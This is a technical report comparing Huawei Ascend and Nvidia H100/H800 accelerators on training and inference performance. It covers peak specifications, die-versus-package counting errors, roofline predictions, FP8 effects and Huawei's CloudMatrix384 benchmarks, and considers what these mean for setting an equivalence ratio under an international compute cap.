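# Huawei Ascend and Nvidia accelerators: performance ratios in training and in inference, and what they mean for a compute cap

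## The chips, the two kinds of work and the idea of an equivalence ratio

The Chinese company Huawei makes the Ascend 910B and 910C, which are accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of AI. Chinese firms buy them for training (making a new model) and inference (running a finished one), while most of the world buys chips from the American company Nvidia for both. Ascend chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, on the market since 2022, and the H800, a version for China with the same peak arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. Engineers and analysts often say that an Ascend chip comes closer to these H100-class chips in inference than in training.

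That remark is useful to someone buying chips, but it raises a problem for two states that agree on a compute cap, a limit on the AI computing power each may hold or use. If one state uses Nvidia chips and the other uses Huawei's, the cap needs a common unit, and so it needs an exchange rate between the two makes. If the remark is right, no single rate suits both training and inference. A rate that equalizes training capacity gives the Ascend state more inference capacity than the other state, while a rate that equalizes inference capacity leaves it with less training capacity. How much this matters depends on the size of the gap between the two rates, and the apparent size of that gap depends a good deal on how people count.

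### Training, prefill and decode

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, a model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the system adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, after each batch. Each token requires a forward pass, which makes the prediction, and a backward pass, which calculates the adjustments and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Large training runs spread this work over thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results.

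Inference needs only the forward pass, but it has two stages that load a chip very differently. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a review of the field, describes both. During prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt in parallel and stores intermediate results for later use. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and for each token it must fetch the model's parameters and those stored results from memory again. Prefill speed therefore depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic, while decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip reads and writes its own memory. Training usually depends mainly on arithmetic too, so in this respect prefill resembles training more than it resembles decode.

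Many current models use a mixture-of-experts design, which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that runs on both Huawei and Nvidia chips, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, choosing 8 experts out of 256. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but saves no memory, because all the experts have to stay loaded. Tokens must also travel between the chips that hold the experts. Memory and the links between chips therefore matter more for these models than for dense ones.

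A number format determines how many bits a chip uses for each value and how those bits represent it. BF16 and FP16 are 16-bit floating-point formats, FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format, and INT8 stores 8-bit whole numbers. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory each value takes up and, on the chips compared here, doubles the peak rate of arithmetic. The 910C supports BF16, FP16 and INT8 but, unlike the H100, not FP8. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei and the cloud company SiliconFlow, argues that INT8 gives comparable efficiency without FP8 hardware. It makes this argument for inference, using a model that others had already trained. A comparison of the two chips may therefore set INT8 on the 910C against FP8 on the H100, which is reasonable if it states both formats.

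### Four chips on paper

Peak compute is the theoretical maximum rate at which a chip can do arithmetic, which no real workload reaches. It is measured in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s, or strictly TOPS for whole-number arithmetic).

| | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H100 (SXM) | Nvidia H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak at 16 bits, TFLOP/s | 280–400, by variant | about 750–800 | 989 | 989 |
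| Peak at 8 bits, trillions per second | 590–800 (910B3 to 910B1) | about 1,500 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| Memory | 64 GB (910B4: 32 GB) | 128 GB | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6–1.8 TB/s (910B4: 0.8) | 3.2 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Link speed, both directions | at least 64 GB/s | 700 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| Release | in documents from October 2022 | volume production early 2025 | 2022 | 2023 |

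The 910B column gives a range because "910B" covers several models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found at least four in Huawei's technical documents, with 20 to 25 active cores and peaks from 280 to 400 TFLOP/s. On specifications alone, that is 0.28 to 0.40 of an H100's peak. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Huawei paper on training, lists the 910B1 at 400 TFLOP/s and the 910B2 at 376. The two sources disagree on memory bandwidth. CSET gives 1.6 TB/s for the larger models, while *MindVL* gives 1.8 TB/s.

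Inconsistent names make this worse. Huawei's first-generation chip of 2019 came in a model called the "910 B", with a space, which is an older and different product from the 910B. Zuo and colleagues write only "Ascend 910" when they mean the dual-die chip usually called the 910C. *ForgeTrain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses "Ascend 910", but its code sets the number of cores at 20, which fits a smaller 910B. A reader who assumed that both papers meant the same chip would be comparing two chips that differ by a factor of more than two.

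The name "H100" also covers more than one version. The 989 TFLOP/s figure is for the SXM version, which *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on matrix arithmetic, uses as its reference point. Nvidia also sells the H100 as a PCIe card. *AscendFHE* (2026), a paper on running encrypted computations on Huawei and Nvidia chips, lists that card at 756 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,513 at 8 bits. The 910C's rated throughput is level with the PCIe card's and about a quarter below the SXM version's. Here, "H100" means the SXM version unless otherwise stated.

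The link speeds are the least certain figures in the table. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the 910C 2,800 gigabits per second in one direction, which is 350 gigabytes per second, or 700 in both directions combined. The table uses the commonly quoted figures for the two Nvidia chips. Chen and colleagues give 600 GB/s for the H800, which is probably an error. They list only a standard PCIe connection at 64 GB/s for the 910B, but the 910 family also has Huawei's own chip-to-chip link, so 64 is best read as a minimum. Whatever the exact values, the 910C's links are slower than the H100's and faster than the H800's, so the choice between those two Nvidia chips matters here in a way it doesn't for arithmetic.

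Huawei has put much of its effort into those links. Its CloudMatrix384 is a supernode, a set of accelerators connected fast enough to work as one machine. It has 384 910Cs across 16 racks. The 910C's best published inference results come from such a machine, so they show how the chip performs in that setting.

### One package, two dies

A die is a single piece of silicon, and a package is the finished component that goes on a circuit board. The H100 package has one compute die, while the 910C package has two identical ones. According to Zuo and colleagues, the 910C's dies share eight stacks of memory, and each die has 24 cores for matrix arithmetic and its own network connections. Software often presents each die as a separate device.

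That design decision explains most of the confusion over how fast a 910C is. The press figures are for the whole package. Tom's Hardware's article on the cluster gives 780 TFLOP/s at BF16, and its *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives "up to 800" at FP16. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm relaying a Chinese report, also gives 800 and calls the chip "roughly 80%" of an H100. That percentage is right for arithmetic, but the 910C has 96% of the H100's memory bandwidth.

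The peak for Zuo and colleagues has to be calculated, because they don't print one beside their results. They report 5,655 tokens per second for prefill and, for the same run, 3.76 tokens per second per TFLOP/s of peak. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a peak of 1,504 TFLOP/s at INT8, and therefore 752 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of scientific computing on Ascend chips, gives a peak of 378.9 TFLOP/s and specifies that this is per die. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training software from Huawei and Zhejiang University, uses what it calls a "per-chip" peak of about 353 TFLOP/s.

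Is 353 a chip or a die? Elsewhere Sun and colleagues report 67.43 TFLOP/s "per logical die" at 19.1% of peak, and 67.43 divided by 0.191 is 353. It is a die. On a common footing the published peaks then look like this:

| Source | Per die | Per package | Package ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware (roadmap article), TrendForce | 400 | 800 | 0.81 |
| Tom's Hardware (cluster article) | 390 | 780 | 0.79 |
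| Xue and colleagues | 379 | 758 | 0.77 |
| Zuo and colleagues (derived) | 376 | 752 | 0.76 |
| Sun and colleagues (derived) | 353 | 706 | 0.71 |

Part of the remaining spread of about 13% comes from which units are counted in peak performance. Each core in these chips has a matrix unit, which does most of the computation, and two smaller vector units. CSET found that Huawei began including the vector units in its advertised peaks with the 910B, which brings each core to 8,704 operations per clock cycle. Xue and colleagues' figure for the matrix units of a 20-core 910B implies 8,192 per core without them. For a die with 24 cores at 1.8 GHz, counting all the units gives 376 TFLOP/s, and counting only the matrix units gives 354. These nearly match the values behind Zuo and colleagues' results and Sun and colleagues' results, respectively. Neither paper shows this calculation, but the two teams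 were very likely describing the same hardware.

A 13% disagreement is tolerable, but confusing one die with a two-die package causes a twofold error, and the mistake is easy to make. Sun and colleagues trained a model on 384 physical cards, which their software treated as 768 ranks (a rank is one worker process, here one die). The run handled about 421,000 tokens per second, or 549 per rank and 1,097 per card, and a careless reader could compare either number with one H100. Zuo and colleagues use both units in the same paper, reporting serving speeds per package and tests of individual operations per die. Specialists at CSET may have confused the two when they concluded from the documents that Huawei had cut the 910C from 50 cores to 24, down to the level of a 910B. Zuo and colleagues count 24 cores on each of two dies, so the later document may have described only one die.

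The most common measure of training efficiency has the same problem. Model FLOPs utilization, or MFU, is the share of peak compute that goes into the calculations the model itself needs. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, divides the observed rate of those calculations by the combined 16-bit peak of all the accelerators. Sun and colleagues report an MFU of 48% for one of their runs. The same run at the same speed would score 45% if the peak of a die were taken as 376 TFLOP/s, and under 23% if the speed of one die were divided by the peak of a whole package.

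The numerator of MFU also depends on what a team chooses to count. Sun and colleagues count only the experts that process each token, and only the half of the attention calculation (the step that relates tokens to one another) that training on text requires. A team that counted the full attention calculation would report a higher MFU for the same work.

MFU also says nothing by itself about which chip is faster. An Ascend chip at 40% and an H100 at 40% are equally well used, and the H100 still does more. To compare them, multiply back:

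training ratio = (Ascend MFU × Ascend peak) ÷ (Nvidia MFU × Nvidia peak)

If the two chips have peak speeds of 752 and 989 TFLOP/s and both run at 40% utilization, the equivalence ratio is 0.76. The formula holds only if both teams trained the same model and counted its arithmetic operations in the same way.

### Counting one chip in units of another

An equivalence ratio is the number of Nvidia chips that one Ascend chip counts as. A compute cap needs such a ratio. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, converts every accelerator into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 based on its rated processing power. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and counts them as 880,000 H100s, or about 0.59 each. Epoch AI adds that this method doesn't account for memory, software or differences between workloads, and that Huawei's real performance is probably lower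 than its H100-equivalent figure.

Comparing delivered performance takes more than one number. The training ratio is the training throughput of one Ascend chip divided by that of one named Nvidia chip. The inference ratio is the same calculation for running a finished model, with separate values for prefill and decode where the data allow. The divergence is the inference ratio divided by the training ratio. If it is 1, a single equivalence ratio fits both kinds of work. If it is above 1, the Ascend chip compares better with the Nvidia chip in inference than in training, as is commonly said of Ascend chips.

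Some invented figures show how the choice of ratio changes what a cap allows. Say an H100 trains a model at 1,000 tokens per second and a 910C at 600, while in inference the H100 delivers 2,000 and the 910C 1,800. The training ratio is then 0.6, the inference ratio 0.9 and the divergence 1.5. Suppose a cap allows 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the parties count each 910C as 0.6 of an H100, a state using Ascend chips may hold about 167,000 of them, which can do the inference of 150,000 H100s. If they count each as 0.9, it may hold about 111,000, which can do the training of about 67,000 H100s.

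Counting dies instead of packages would halve both ratios and leave the divergence at 1.5, provided the same unit was used for both. Often it won't be, because training logs tend to report per die and serving results per package. Mixing the units can create or hide a difference between training and inference. In this example, counting dies for training and packages for inference lowers the training ratio to 0.3 and leaves the inference ratio at 0.9, for a divergence of 3. The reverse gives a divergence of 0.75, which would wrongly suggest that Ascend chips compare better with Nvidia's in training than in inference.

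An equivalence ratio must also specify the Nvidia chip. Tom's Hardware compares the 910C with the B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, and gets a ratio of 0.3 in 16-bit arithmetic. Against an H100, the same 780 TFLOP/s gives a ratio of 0.79. Both figures are correct, but they shouldn't be averaged or read as a range because they use different baselines. Readers can convert between the two for peak compute, since the peaks of both Nvidia chips are public. Converting between them for delivered performance requires measuring how much faster a B200 is than an H100 on the particular model being run.

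Some of the newer evidence concerns a later generation, the Ascend 950, which Huawei sells in two versions with the same compute die. The 950PR, in volume production since early 2026, has 128 GB of memory at 1.6 TB/s, half the bandwidth of a 910C. The 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, has up to 144 GB at 4 TB/s. Both support FP8 at about 1,000 TFLOP/s, roughly half the rate of an H100, and a 4-bit format at twice that speed. Their 16-bit rate is also about half that of an H100, so a 950 should be slower than the older 910C in 16-bit work. Huawei also matches its chips to kinds of work, but it divides inference between the two versions. Converge Digest reports that Huawei intends the PR for prefill and recommendation systems and the DT for decode and training.

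## What the hardware specifications predict

Peak compute and memory bandwidth are enough for a rough prediction of how two chips will compare on a given job. Engineers usually make it with the roofline model. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online guide to running language models, lists what limits any chip: how fast it calculates, how fast it moves data and how much data it can hold. The simplest version of the model uses only the two speeds:

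time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak compute) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

It takes the larger time, and not the sum, because a well-programmed chip fetches its next data while it works on the current data.

At 8 bits, the 910C does arithmetic at 0.76 times the H100's rate (1,504 against 1,979 trillion operations per second) and reads memory at 0.96 times the H100's rate (3.2 against 3.35 TB/s). For any job that both chips do in the same way, the model therefore predicts that the 910C will run at between 0.76 and 0.96 times the H100's speed, depending on the job's mix of arithmetic and memory reading.

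Where a job falls in that range depends on how many operations it does for each byte it reads from memory. Patel and Singh define a critical value, peak compute divided by memory bandwidth, below which bandwidth limits a chip's speed and above which compute does. At 8 bits, the critical value is 470 operations per byte for the 910C and 591 for the H100. At 16 bits, where peak compute is half as high, the values are 235 and 295.

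Training involves far more operations per byte than these values, because the chip processes thousands of tokens at once. With 4,096 tokens at 16 bits, it reads each two-byte weight (a parameter that multiplies an input) once and does 8,192 operations with it, or 4,096 per byte. Prefill works in much the same way. The model therefore predicts a ratio of 0.76 for both, and any difference between training and inference has to come from decode.

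### Decode as the batch grows

Chips usually decode requests in batches, reading each weight once and using it for every request in the batch. With 8-bit weights, each byte is used for one multiplication and one addition per request, so a batch of N requests performs 2N operations per byte. The 910C reaches its critical value at 235 requests and the H100 at about 295. *How fast can an LLM go?*, an online explainer, calculates the same threshold for the H100.

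Take Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, which fill 70 GB at 8 bits. Counting only the weights, one decode step (one new token for every request) takes this long:

| Requests in the batch | H100, milliseconds | 910C, milliseconds | 910C ÷ H100 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 21.9 | 0.96 |
| 235 | 20.9 | 21.9 | 0.96 |
| 265 | 20.9 | 24.7 | 0.85 |
| 295 | 20.9 | 27.5 | 0.76 |
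| 400 | 28.3 | 37.2 | 0.76 |

In batches of up to 235 requests, the time per step on both chips is limited by reading weights, so extra requests add no time. Between 235 and 295 requests, the 910C is limited by arithmetic while the H100 is still limited by reading weights, and the ratio of 910C to H100 throughput falls from 0.96 to 0.76. Above 295, arithmetic limits both chips and the ratio stays at 0.76.

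The example leaves out a great deal, most importantly the stored context, which holds the intermediate results from earlier tokens. Each request has its own context to read, in addition to the weights that all requests share. By Patel and Singh's formula, 4,096 tokens of context take up 1.34 GB in this model. On the 910C, each extra request of that length adds 0.09 milliseconds of arithmetic and 0.42 milliseconds of reading, so arithmetic never becomes the limit, however large the batch. It can become the limit only when the context is shorter than about 900 tokens on the 910C or 720 on the H100. For this model, with prompts of ordinary length, the predicted decode ratio is therefore 0.96 at any batch size.

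DeepSeek's models use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses the stored context and does more arithmetic per byte of it. *AMLA* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a Huawei paper on running MLA on the 910C, compares attention designs at 16 bits. Conventional multi-head attention does 1 operation per byte of context, and the grouped-query design that Llama 3 uses does 8. MLA with 128 heads does about 242, or about 484 if the model processes two tokens per step. At 242, arithmetic just becomes the limit on the 910C (critical value 235), while memory bandwidth still limits the H100 (critical value 295), which gives a ratio of 0.93. At 484, arithmetic limits both chips and the ratio is back at 0.76.

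The experts in these models have a similar effect. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so each expert handles on average one request in 32 and reaches the 910C's threshold of 235 only at about 7,500 requests. A single chip can't hold that many. But Zuo and colleagues spread the experts over 160 910Cs with 96 requests each, or 15,360 in all, which gives each expert more than 400 tokens per step. A supernode can thus make arithmetic the limit on the expert calculations in decode, and the 910C compares worst with the H100 when arithmetic is the limit.

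Memory capacity, by contrast, favors the 910C, which has 128 GB to the H100's 80 and can therefore take larger batches. With Llama 3 70B on a single chip, the H100 has room for 7 requests of 4,096 tokens and the 910C for 43, and the 910C produces more than three times as many tokens per second. But few operators would run the model on a single H100. If they spread it over eight chips of either make and fill the memory, the ratio of 910C to H100 throughput is about 1.0, though each user waits 40 milliseconds per token on the 910Cs and 24 on the H100s. The upper bound of 0.96 therefore holds only for equal batches.

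The bounds also assume that both chips reach the same share of their theoretical speeds. They nearly do when bandwidth is the limit. Zuo and colleagues measured an attention program on the 910C at 84.1% of peak bandwidth, against 89.6% for DeepSeek's program on the H800. That difference lowers the bound from 0.96 to about 0.90. When arithmetic is the limit, the shares can differ more, and the 910C's can be the higher one. Liao and colleagues reached 614 TFLOP/s with their attention program on the 910C, while DeepSeek's reached 660 on an H800, a ratio of 0.93 where the specifications predict 0.76. The H800 managed only 66.7% of its peak, partly because it lowers its clock speed under heavy load. This is one operation that Huawei's engineers had heavily optimised, so it is weak evidence about whole models, but it shows that the ratio can exceed 0.76.

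### The 910B, and whether Ascend chips are rich in compute

A 910B is roughly half a 910C, so both bounds roughly halve, but the gap between them depends on the 910B variant. The table below compares each chip with the H100 at 16 bits, using the peak compute rates and bandwidths that CSET found for the 910B family. The fourth column divides the bandwidth ratio by the compute ratio. This is the largest gap between decode and training performance that the basic model allows at equal batch sizes, and it occurs when arithmetic limits training and memory limits decode.

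| Chip | Compute ÷ H100 | Bandwidth ÷ H100 | Bandwidth ratio ÷ compute ratio | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 235 |
| 910C, matrix units only | 0.71 | 0.96 | 1.34 | 221 |
| 910B1 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.18 | 250 |
| 910B2 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 1.26 | 235 |
| 910B3 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.51 | 196 |
| 910B4 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 350 |

The second row is arguably the fairer comparison for the 910C, since Nvidia's peak counts only the H100's matrix units. It also fits Liao and colleagues' finding that 614 TFLOP/s is 86.8% of peak, which implies a peak of 707 TFLOP/s. The last row contradicts the usual claim. The 910B4 has half the memory bandwidth of the other 910B variants, so on paper it compares better with the H100 in training than in decode.

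These figures are uncertain. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on metering computing power, Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for the 910B. The paper uses a third-party estimate, which flopper.io compiled from CSET's analysis, and allows for an error of 6% either way. The differences between 910B models are much larger than that, so an inspector who knows only that a data centre has "910Bs" can't tell whether the predicted divergence is 0.84 or 1.51.

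*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a Huawei paper about training a 718-billion-parameter model, describes Ascend chips as having a large ratio of computing power to memory and communication bandwidth, which seems to contradict most of the table. If the ratio were larger than the H100's, Ascend chips should compare less well with the H100 in decode than in training, because decode depends more on bandwidth.

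*SGEMM-cube* gives 213 operations per byte for Huawei's original 910 and 153 for Nvidia's A100, the chip that preceded the H100. The remark that the Ascend ratio is large is correct for every Ascend chip in the table when compared with the A100, but only for the 910B4 when compared with the H100, which has a ratio of 295.

Comparing the links between chips leads to a similar conclusion. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the 910B's link bandwidth as 392 GB/s, well above the 64 GB/s of a standard PCIe connection. At 376 TFLOP/s, a 910B does about 960 operations for each byte its links can carry, compared with 520 for the A100, about 1,100 for the H100 and about 2,470 for the H800. Pangu's designers were right to plan around scarce bandwidth, but the H100 has even less link bandwidth relative to its compute.

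The prediction also depends on which version of the H100 is used for comparison. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) uses the H100 NVL, which has lower peak compute (835 TFLOP/s) and faster memory (3.9 TB/s). The 910C has 0.90 of that card's compute and 0.82 of its bandwidth, so the predicted divergence falls to 0.91. A treaty that specified only "H100" would therefore leave the direction of the predicted difference unclear.

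### What FP8 does to the training ratio

The comparisons so far have used number formats of the same width on both chips. The 910C does not support FP8, which matters more for training than for inference, where INT8 can replace it.

INT8 spaces its 256 values evenly, so developers have to choose a scale that covers the largest numbers without rounding away the small ones. This is manageable for a finished model because its weights no longer change. Zuo and colleagues search for good scales in advance, adjust the scale for each token as it arrives, and keep the most sensitive operations at 16 or 32 bits. Their INT8 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored about as well as DeepSeek's own service across 16 benchmarks, with 90.8 against 91.1 on the general-knowledge test MMLU. In training, the weights keep changing, and the gradients (the values used to adjust them) vary greatly in size. A floating-point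 format suits gradients better because it spaces its values finely near zero and coarsely far from it.

An H100 can train partly in FP8, while a 910C trains in BF16. xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*, an analyst's page, notes that the H100 runs FP8 at twice its BF16 rate, and it treats Ascend mainly as an alternative for inference. If H100 training got the full doubling, the 910C-to-H100 training ratio on paper would drop from 0.76 to 0.38, or to 0.39 with the slightly higher peak that Tom's Hardware gives for the 910C.

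No real run gets the whole benefit, because FP8 speeds up only some of the work. Suppose matrix multiplications that can use FP8 take up 60% of a training step in BF16. Halving their time shortens the step by 30%, which makes training 1.43 times as fast and gives a ratio of 0.53. The actual share varies with the model and the cluster.

DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, is the best-known large example. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, using FP8 for most large matrix multiplications and higher precision for attention and some smaller operations. Its technical report gives 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, each chip delivered about 340 TFLOP/s, which is 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak and 17% of its FP8 peak. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in BF16 on 16,384 H100s. *RAPID-LLM* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2025) puts utilization in that run at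 about 38%, or about 375 TFLOP/s per chip.

The FP8 run did slightly less useful arithmetic per chip than the BF16 run. FP8 may still have helped DeepSeek, since a mixture-of-experts model on chips with slow links is much harder to train efficiently than a dense model on H100s. But the comparison does make 0.38 look like a poor default for a training ratio, because that figure applies only to runs that use FP8, and only if the H100 user gets the format's full benefit.

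The next Ascend generation removes this asymmetry. Huawei lists a 64-chip system of Ascend 950DTs at 58.8 PFLOP/s (thousands of TFLOP/s) in 8-bit floating point and 31.1 at 16 bits. Per chip, that is 0.46 and 0.49 of an H100, so the choice of format hardly affects the ratio. But the 950DT also has 1.19 times the H100's memory bandwidth, and its predicted divergence in decode is about 2.4 to 2.6, far more than the 910C's. For the 950PR, *ascend 910*, a reference page on Huawei's chips, gives nearly the same compute with 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth. That puts its divergence close to 1, so the 950DT and 950PR would need very different decode ratings even though they have the same compute die.

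### What training adds

The roofline model treats training as a long series of calculations on one chip. Real training also loses time in other ways, but this changes the ratio only if one make of chip loses a larger share of its time than the other. For example, the ratio stays at 0.76 if both clusters are idle for 10% of a run, but falls to 0.68 if the Ascend cluster is idle for 20% and the Nvidia cluster for 10%.

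The backward pass needs its own kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a chip. Inference never uses them, so a year spent speeding up decode may not make training any faster. Kernels are laborious to tune on Ascend because, as Liao and colleagues explain, its matrix and vector units have separate memories and exchange data through the chip's shared cache or main memory. The vector units are also slow. Xue and colleagues list 11.8 TFLOP/s per die at 32 bits, or 23.6 for the two-die 910C, while *SGEMM-cube* lists 67 for the H100's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A step that depended on this kind of arithmetic would run at about 0.35 of the H100's speed, well below the supposed lower bound. Inference has such steps too, but training has more.

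Training also takes far more memory than inference. Besides the weights, the chips must hold gradients and the optimizer's state, the running averages that determine the size of each adjustment. Together these commonly take 16 bytes per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model that fits in 70 GB for inference needs 1,120 GB for training, before any intermediate results. That fills 14 H100s, 9 910Cs or 18 910Bs, so memory capacity favors the 910C over the H100 and puts the 910B at a disadvantage. When memory runs short, engineers discard intermediate results and recalculate them in the backward pass, which takes time but doesn't count toward MFU. Huawei's Pangu team did this for selected operations and temporarily moved other data to the host computer's memory.

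Chips also lose time waiting for one another. Large training runs often divide a model's layers among groups of chips that work in sequence, like an assembly line, and some groups sit idle while the line fills and empties. *Pangu Ultra MoE* reports that on about 6,000 Ascend chips, this idle time was 18.98% with the ordinary schedule and 10.49% after the team gave each group two smaller blocks of layers. Uneven use of the experts adds to the waiting, because the other chips must wait for the busiest one to finish.

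Training, unlike inference, also requires chips to exchange gradients after the backward pass. In effect, this adds a third time to the roofline formula, bytes sent divided by link speed. With links at 700 GB/s, the 910C's ratio for this exchange is 0.78 against the H100 and 1.75 against the H800. Blablová and Rahman list 540 GB/s for the 910C, which would make the ratios 0.60 and 1.35. At either speed, a training step dominated by communication inside a supernode could run faster on 910Cs than on H800s.

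Failures also waste more work in training than in inference. If a server fails during inference, it loses the requests it was handling. If one fails during a large training run, thousands of chips stop, reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since it was saved. Karfakis and colleagues recount that Meta had more than 400 unexpected interruptions while training Llama 3.1 405B, even on Nvidia hardware with mature software. Huawei's equivalent software, CANN, appeared twelve years after Nvidia's CUDA, and Blablová and Rahman report that developers often complain of its bugs and crashes. These complaints are a reason to expect more lost time on Ascend clusters, but they don't show how often the clusters fail.

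Even detailed models predict performance imperfectly. Huawei's simulator for the Pangu run modeled arithmetic, memory and communication, and it predicted 15.49 seconds for a training step that took 17.20. Karfakis and colleagues' simulator, which they checked against 124 training and inference cases on Nvidia chips, was off by 10% on average. The 26% difference between the 910C's two bounds is not very large compared with errors of that size.

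### The divergence on paper

The table below compares the 910C with the H100 SXM, using 8-bit inference on both chips, equal batch sizes, and BF16 training on the 910C. The decode column assumes that memory is the limit.

| Training on the H100 | Training ratio | Divergence in prefill | Divergence in decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 1.26 |
| FP8, 1.43 times as fast as BF16 | 0.53 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
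| FP8, twice as fast as BF16 | 0.38 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

A real service does both prefill and decode, so its figure lies between the last two columns. For DeepSeek's models on a supernode, the figure should be nearer the prefill column, because much of their decode work is also limited by arithmetic. If both sides train in BF16, the specifications can account for a divergence of at most about 1.3. A larger divergence would have to come from software, memory capacity, links or failures, and several of those can change while the chips stay the same.

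## Huawei's measurements of inference on the 910C

Huawei's own tests put the 910C at about 0.9 of an H100 in inference. That is within the range expected from the specifications for decode, but well above the 0.76 expected for prefill. Zuo and colleagues published the results in June 2025. They ran DeepSeek-R1 in INT8 on 256 of the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix384. They used 96 chips for prefill, in six groups of 16, and the other 160 for decode, as a single group with one expert on each die.

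In prefill, each chip processed 16,384 tokens at a time, in prompts of 4,096 tokens. In decode, each chip served 96 requests at once, each with 4,096 tokens of stored context, and had to produce a new token for each request within 50 milliseconds.

The team measured prefill and decode separately, as did the Nvidia publications it used for comparison. The figures therefore show each stage under full load, not the performance of a service handling whole requests. At these speeds, the 96 prefill chips could read about 543,000 tokens per second and the 160 decode chips could write about 311,000, so this split suits work in which the answers are more than half as long as the prompts.

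### Tokens per chip and tokens per unit of peak

The Nvidia figures below come from SGLang, an open-source program for serving models that its developers ran on H100s, and from DeepSeek, which serves its own models on H800s. DeepSeek has published a profile (a detailed timing record of its software running) and statistics from its live service. Figures marked "ideal" assume that tokens are spread perfectly evenly over the experts.

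| Stage | Nvidia baseline | Nvidia, tokens/s per chip | 910C, tokens/s per chip | Ratio per chip | Ratio per unit of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | SGLang, H100 | 6,288 | 5,655 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| Prefill | SGLang, H100, ideal | 7,417 | 6,688 (ideal) | 0.90 | 1.19 |
| Prefill | DeepSeek profile, H800 | 7,839 | 5,655 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Prefill | DeepSeek profile, H800 | 7,839 | 6,688 (ideal) | 0.85 | 1.12 |
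| Prefill | DeepSeek live service, H800 | 4,026 | 5,655 | 1.40 | 1.85 |
| Decode | SGLang, H100, partly simulated | 2,172 | 1,943 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| Decode | DeepSeek profile, H800 | 2,325 | 1,943 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| Decode | DeepSeek live service, H800 | 1,850 | 1,943 | 1.05 | 1.38 |

Zuo and colleagues claim to exceed the published Nvidia results, based on the last column, which divides each chip's throughput by its 8-bit peak. Because the 910C's peak is 0.76 of either Nvidia chip's, this multiplies every ratio by 1.32, so any per-chip ratio above 0.76 rises above 1. Tokens per unit of peak is a reasonable measure of how well software uses a chip, but not of how much work the chip does. The 910C has lower throughput per chip in every controlled comparison. If 0.90 is the right per-chip ratio for inference, a cap that rated the 910C at 0.76 on peak compute would understate its inference performance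 by about 15%.

Even the efficiency claim depends on the ideal prefill figure of 6,688 tokens per second, which appears in the paper's abstract but is a projection. The system handled 5,655 tokens per second in its default configuration, and at that rate the 910C falls slightly behind DeepSeek's profile per unit of peak compute as well.

Later coverage omitted much of this. Tom's Hardware reported that the cluster had surpassed the H800 and the H100. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* lists 6,688 tokens per second for prefill and 1,943 for decode and calls them better than an H100's. The decode figure is lower than the H100's 2,172, and the prefill figure is higher than the H100's only if ideal balancing is assumed for the Ascend chip but not for the H100.

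### How far the baseline moves the ratio

The same 910C result gives a prefill ratio from 0.72 to 1.40, depending on the comparison. The highest ratios come from comparing it with DeepSeek's live service, and they are the least useful. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) relays the service's statistics, which cover 24 hours of real traffic and 608 billion input tokens. Real users send prompts of uneven length at uneven times, whereas Huawei's test kept every chip fully loaded with identical work. The live service also had a longer average context in decode (4,989 tokens) than Huawei's test. A fair comparison would require a day of public traffic on 910Cs.

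The prefill ratio also depends on whether cached tokens are counted. DeepSeek had already processed 56.3% of the input tokens for earlier requests and fetched the stored results. Zuo and colleagues rightly exclude these tokens, which gives 4,026 tokens per second for each H800. Including them would raise that figure to 9,213 and lower the ratio from 1.40 to 0.61.

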